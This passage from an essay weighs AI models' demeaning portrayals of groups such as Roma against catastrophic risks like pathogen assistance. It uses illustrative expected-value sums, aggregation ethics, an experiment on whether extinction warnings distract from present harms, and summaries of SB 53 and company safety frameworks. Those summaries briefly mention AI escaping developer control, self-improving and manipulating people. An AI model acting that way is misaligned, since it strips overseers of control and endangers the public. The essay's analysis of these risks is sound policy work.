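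The answer depends least on the value of a statistical life, since the Department's figure has risen only from $9.1 million to $14.2 million since 2012. It depends more on the value of an exposure, which varies widely with the kind of portrayal, and most on the size of the disaster. Going from a million deaths to extinction changes the answer by a factor of 8,000, even without counting future generations.

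The calculation shows how to weigh small injuries against a chance of catastrophe, but a company deciding what to do would also need to know how far a particular piece of work reduces the probability of disaster. A month of testing whether a model helps people make pathogens might cut it by 1 in 70,000 or by 1 in 70 million. There are no past cases from which to estimate the reduction, so two analysts who agreed on every figure in the table could still disagree about what the company should do.

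### Whether limited aggregation rules the calculation out

Voorhoeve would object to the second line of the sum, which converts insults into an equivalent number of lives. If $200 million could save 14 hospital patients who would otherwise certainly die, his rule would require saving them, no matter how many insults the money could prevent instead.

Work on catastrophic risk is different because it usually improves each person's chance of survival only slightly. Suppose the billion exposures fall on 100 million people, ten each, and the same people face the risk of the disaster. The company can spare each of them ten demeaning portrayals, worth $2, or lower each person's chance of dying by 1 in 7.1 million, which is also worth $2 at the official rate. People accept risks of roughly that size when they drive across town. Neither benefit is obviously trivial compared with the other.

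In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist who can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing everyone in a country of 100 million. The research would save 50 lives on average. But it would improve each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million, which gives each of them a very weak claim compared with a patient's claim to be saved from certain death. Curran concludes that people who are sceptical of aggregation should also be sceptical of many efforts to protect the far future. She leaves open whether people have selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe.

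The principle that a trillion insults can't outweigh a death may also imply that a tiny chance of catastrophe can't outweigh a few certain deaths. Someone who thinks preventing extinction should come first can't easily apply the principle to insults and then ignore it when choosing between AI security research and a hospital.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, tries to avoid this result. In one case, eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-ten-thousand chance of all being killed, while a hundred Texans face certain death. Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers, since this saves 800 lives on average. The problem with judging claims only by each person's own risk is that it would have us save one named Californian from certain death instead of 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick to die, since each New Yorker has only a small chance of being picked.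 Francis concludes that a claim against a small risk of death should count even when it competes with a claim against certain death.

That seems right about the lottery, and it helps the case for work on catastrophes. But it doesn't settle whether insults can count against a small risk of death. If only the worst thing that could happen to someone mattered, insults would never count, and a company would have to spend all the money it could on reducing the risk of death before it spent any on preventing insults. Hardly anyone believes this. Lazar (2016) observes in *Aggregation and Risk* that nobody thinks we must give priority to every chance of saving a life, however small.

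Yet if we may accept small risks of death to prevent small harms, it is hard to deny that enough small harms can outweigh a death. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, points out that it seems acceptable to cure someone's headache with a treatment that carries a tiny risk of killing them. If the risk is one in ten million and doctors treat 100 million people, about ten will die so that the others' headaches can be cured. Dougherty argues that we can't consistently accept each treatment and also hold that it is wrong to cure many headaches instead of saving a life. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues similarly that most people are already committed to the view that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

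A defender of limited aggregation can reply that each patient takes the risk for their own benefit, but this only partly helps with AI. A Roma user might reasonably prefer a chatbot that doesn't insult her to a 1 in 7.1 million better chance of surviving a disaster. A banker whom the chatbot never insults would bear the same extra risk and gain nothing. Because insults fall mostly on some groups and a pandemic could kill anyone, the company can't show each person that spending money to prevent insults is in their own interest, so it has to weigh some people's interests against others'.

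Under limited aggregation, preventing the deaths therefore clearly takes priority when they are certain or likely. When each person's risk is tiny, supporters of limited aggregation disagree about how to apply it, and the expected-value calculation may still apply. The calculation would then be a reasonable rough guide, provided that the company counts repeated contempt towards the same people as one serious harm and not as thousands of 20-cent ones.

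### The next dollar

Even if catastrophic risk is far larger in total, the next dollar might do more good elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, or $142 billion. Suppose also that demeaning portrayals do $2 billion of harm, from 10 billion exposures at 20 cents each. The expected harm from the disaster is then 71 times as large.

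Now suppose the company has another million dollars to spend. A better filter would prevent 20 million exposures, worth $4 million. Another round of pathogen tests would cut the chance of the disaster by one in ten million, which would save a tenth of a statistical life, worth $1.42 million. The filter is the better purchase, although it deals with the much smaller problem. If the tests cut the chance by one in a million, they would be worth $14.2 million and the company should buy them instead. The two purchases are worth the same when the tests cut the chance by about 1 in 3.5 million.

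The first money spent on a problem often achieves the most. A company that has never checked its model for contemptuous portrayals can probably find the worst ones in a few weeks, while a tenth team working on pathogen tests may add little to the other nine. It is just as possible that pathogen testing is neglected and the work on portrayals is already well covered. If catastrophic risk is bigger in total, that is a good reason to spend more on it overall, but not to spend every new dollar on it.

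Staff hours are also harder to reallocate than money. A linguist who knows how people insult Roma in Bulgarian can't do a virologist's job, so moving her to the pathogen team would waste most of what she could contribute. Computing time, management attention and the days before a release are easier to reallocate, so the two kinds of work are most likely to compete for those.

### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

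Critics such as Bender say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. In each, some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

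Headlines about existential threats from AI made people rate it as more capable of causing such a disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, without lowering their ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm. Ratings of immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, but the increase was smaller in the third and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

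One result did suggest that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment (3,000 participants), people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this just missed statistical significance after correction. The third experiment (4,800 participants) found a slight increase in these ratings that could easily have been chance. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about immediate harms.

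The experiments are much weaker evidence about priorities. Participants could raise their ratings of both kinds of risk, whereas a legislature with limited time or a company with few evaluators has to choose between them. The experiments also used a single set of headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The immediate harms included misinformation and job losses as well as bias, so we can learn little from the results about concern for portrayals in particular.

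Evidence about staff and budgets would be more useful, because it could show whether companies that hired people to test for pathogen risks then spent fewer hours on bias. The practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed were short of time for measuring representational harm, but their accounts don't show that work on catastrophic risks was the reason. The reason could just as easily have been a deadline or a new product.

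In the third of these experiments, participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact, if they happened, about the same. The scale stopped at ten, so participants couldn't rate one harm as millions of times larger than another. That probably explains the similar ratings better than a belief that human extinction is no worse than biased software or lost jobs. Participants may also have found extinction hard to take seriously.

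Surveys of experts have a similar gap. Hoes and Gilardi cite one in which the median machine-learning researcher put a 5 per cent probability on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction. The researchers were estimating how likely the harm is, not how it compares with other harms. Neither result could replace the 20 cents or the exchange rate in the calculation above.

### What laws and company policies count

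Laws and company policies also give some harms priority, mostly by setting thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Valued at $14.2 million each, 50 deaths come to $710 million, so the two thresholds are not far apart.

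Five billion insults at 20 cents each would also come to $1 billion. They would not count under SB 53, because they damage no property and don't happen in one incident. In this respect the law is closer to Voorhoeve than to Norcross, since no number of small injuries can reach the threshold. But legislators may have had a more practical reason, since it is fairly easy to tell whether an incident killed 50 people and almost impossible to tell whether a year's output insulted people five billion times. California has separate laws against discrimination in jobs and housing, so leaving a harm out of SB 53 doesn't mean the state gives it no weight.

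Companies' safety frameworks draw similar lines. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covers models that could be used to change people's beliefs and behaviour, but only where this could do severe harm on a large scale. A model that made millions of readers think slightly worse of Roma probably wouldn't qualify. Developers test for bias, as the near-perfect scores on multiple-choice benchmarks show, but these frameworks don't make a model's release depend on the results.

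Other official documents leave the comparison open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a list of 12 risks from generative AI in July 2024, which includes both information about weapons and "harmful bias or homogenization". The list is alphabetical, so an organisation that uses it has to rank the risks itself.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, falls between a fixed threshold and an unranked list. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer would have to test its model's output to discover that it was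 contemptuous of Roma in several languages, but could then reasonably add this to the risks it assesses.
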